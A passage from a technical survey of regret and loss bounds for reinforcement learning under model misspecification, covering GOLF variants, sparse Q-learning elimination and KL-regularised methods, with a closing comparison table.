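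For online learning they modify an optimistic algorithm called GOLF. It keeps every sequence of candidate functions, one per step, that passes the pairwise comparisons. From these it picks the one that predicts the highest value for the starting state, and follows the corresponding policy for an episode. The total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1. The relevant C is the smallest number for which, at each step, a single distribution covers the state-action pairs of every policy up to a factor of C. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. The regret is of order

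εHK + H√(CK log(HKN)),

up to another logarithm under the root. Neither d nor C multiplies ε.

This is compatible with the lower bound of order ε√d, because C equals the number of articles in a one-step problem. With a million articles, the second term stays above a tenth of K until K reaches 100 million, and by then the site could have tried every article 100 times. The method is more useful when C is small. For example, if the learner has 10 actions and its observations depend only on which of 20 hidden states it is in, then C is at most 200, however many different observations there are.

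In problems with low inherent Bellman error, by contrast, C can be very large even when d is moderate, and no method that needs only polynomially many samples can avoid the factor √d. Whether model error grows with the dimension thus depends on what makes exploration possible. The new regression's objective is also neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues give no efficient way to minimise it. They show how to use data to choose the cut-off for disagreements in ordinary regression, but their results for reinforcement learning set it to 3ε.

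### Q-learning with a few relevant features

If only s of the d features have nonzero weights in the approximation of Q*, the loss can be kept to order Hε without assumptions about other policies or coverage. In *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, Du and colleagues explain why two standard approaches do not achieve this bound.

Working backward with Bellman backups can double the error at each step. The other approach is optimistic elimination, as in the 2017 algorithm OLIVE. It follows the candidate with the highest predicted value, then discards all candidates inconsistent with the resulting data. Its guarantee is of order H√M·ε, where M is the Bellman rank, which measures how many independent ways candidates can be inconsistent under different policies. Du and colleagues construct a problem with a single relevant feature in which M equals d, so the factor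 √d returns. This is a weakness of the guarantee, and they don't show that OLIVE actually loses this much. The problem has only d − 1 states, so a learner could solve it by trying everything.

Their own algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate weight vectors for each step, made from all sets of s features and a fine grid of weights. Each round goes as follows:

1. For the first step, choose the candidate that predicts the highest value for the starting state.
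2. For each later step, follow the policy chosen so far to see which states it reaches, and choose the candidate with the highest average predicted value in those states.
3. Run the complete policy and compute, for each step, how much the prediction exceeds the reward plus the predicted value of the next state, on average.
4. If this excess is at most about 2ε at every step, and ε at the last one, return the policy. Otherwise remove the chosen candidate at every step where the excess is too large.

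(Line 15 of the published pseudocode has the inequality reversed and would remove the consistent candidates. The text and the proof make the intention clear.)

Suppose sampling and the grid cause no error. The best weights for a step overestimate Q* by at most ε. The candidate for the next step has the highest average prediction in the states that the policy reaches, so its average is at least that of the best weights for that step. Those weights underestimate the true value by at most ε. The excess for the best weights is therefore at most 2ε, and the algorithm never removes them. Errors do not double because the argument only requires predictions at the next step to be high, even if they are inaccurate.

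When the algorithm stops, the predicted value of the starting state is at least the best possible value minus ε. It exceeds what the policy actually earns by the sum of the excesses, which is at most 2(H − 1)ε + ε. The policy thus loses at most

2Hε,

the same as the bound for someone who knows the best weights from the start. For H = 1 this is 2ε, while the elimination method in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* guarantees 4ε. The older method does more, however, since it also estimates the reward of every action to within 2ε.

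The number of samples is polynomial in d and H for a fixed s, but it can still be very large. For d = 100, s = 2, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, with tolerances of 0.01 for the grid and for sampling and a failure probability of 1%, the upper bound is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. The guaranteed loss is then at most 0.8, when the largest possible total reward is 1. The algorithm also needs ε to decide which candidates to remove.

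The matching lower bound comes from the tree with one small reward hidden in each block of T levels. A learner that guarantees a loss below Hε/(2T) with probability 0.9 needs at least 0.1 · T · 2^T samples. For H = 300 and T = 30, guaranteeing a loss below 5ε with that probability takes at least 3.2 billion samples. The algorithm guarantees 600ε, so the actual loss in a problem of this size could fall anywhere in a wide range.

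### Staying close to a reference policy

Some applications, such as fine-tuning a language model with human feedback, penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies model error in this setting. The learner maximises the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its distribution over actions is from the reference. A large η means a weak penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(η · reward), then rescales the results to sum to one.

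Because this policy changes smoothly with the rewards, small errors in the estimates matter less. If every estimate is within b of the true reward, the policy computed from the estimates loses at most ηb²/2, compared with up to 2b for a learner that takes the action with the highest estimate. With b = 0.1 and η = 1, these bounds are 0.005 and 0.2. At the same b, when η is above 40, the penalty is so weak that ηb²/2 exceeds 2b, although 2b remains a valid bound for the regularised learner too. The loss here is relative to the best regularised policy, so it is not directly comparable with ordinary regret.

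Hong and colleagues fit rewards by least squares, add a bonus for uncertainty and model error, and compute the policy from the resulting optimistic estimates. For contextual bandits with n rounds and N candidate reward functions, they state a regret of order

η( D log(Nn) + ε²n ),

where D is a version of the eluder dimension and is of order d for linear models, up to logarithms. The second term has no factor of d, and this can't be right in general. Suppose one of k articles pays r and the others nothing, the reference policy chooses uniformly, and η = 2 log(k)/r. The best regularised policy is worth at least r/2 per round, while a learner that has not found the article earns almost nothing. With nearly orthogonal features, r can be of order ε√d, up to logarithms, and so can the loss per round. The stated model term, ηε², is only of order ε/√d. On a long enough menu, the search lasts until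 the first term is negligible per round, so it cannot make up the difference.

The error seems to be in the size of the bonus. The theorem multiplies the uncertainty by β, which is of order √log(Nn), but it also requires a regularisation constant λ of at least order ε²n. By the definition of the uncertainty, the regression error can be √λ times as large as the uncertainty, so β must be at least of order √λ. With this change, the model term becomes ηdε² per round, which is still quadratic in ε and matches the bound ηb²/2 for estimates that are off by ε√d.

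For episodes of H steps, Hong and colleagues assume that each regularised backup the algorithm computes is within ε of a candidate function, and they state a model term of ηH³ε² per episode. The bandit is the special case H = 1, so this term also needs a factor of d. Both algorithms take ε as an input. If ε is unknown, they suggest running copies with different guesses under a master algorithm, but they do not work out the total regret.

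### Assumptions and error terms

The table gives the loss due to model error, up to constant and logarithmic factors, per episode or for the returned policy. For LSVI-UCB and Sup-LSVI-UCB, ε is the error in rewards and transition probabilities. In the other rows, ε is an error in values or backups, so the powers of H are not directly comparable.

| Method | Main assumption | Access | Loss due to model error | Must the learner know ε? |
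|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration on a design | Values of all policies nearly linear | Simulator | ε√d/(1 − γ)² | Only to set the number and length of runs |
| LSVI-UCB | Rewards and transitions nearly linear | Ordinary | εdH², or ε√d·H² with the smaller bonus | Yes |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB | Rewards and transitions nearly linear | Ordinary | ε√d·H² | No |
| ELEANOR | Backups of linear functions nearly linear | Ordinary | ε√d·H | Yes |
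| GOLF with disagreement-based regression | Backups close to a candidate function, one distribution covers all policies | Ordinary | εH | Yes, or an upper bound |
| Sparse elimination | Q* nearly linear in s features | Ordinary | εH | Yes |
| KL-regularised value iteration | Regularised backups close to a candidate function | Ordinary | ηdH³ε² after the correction | Yes |
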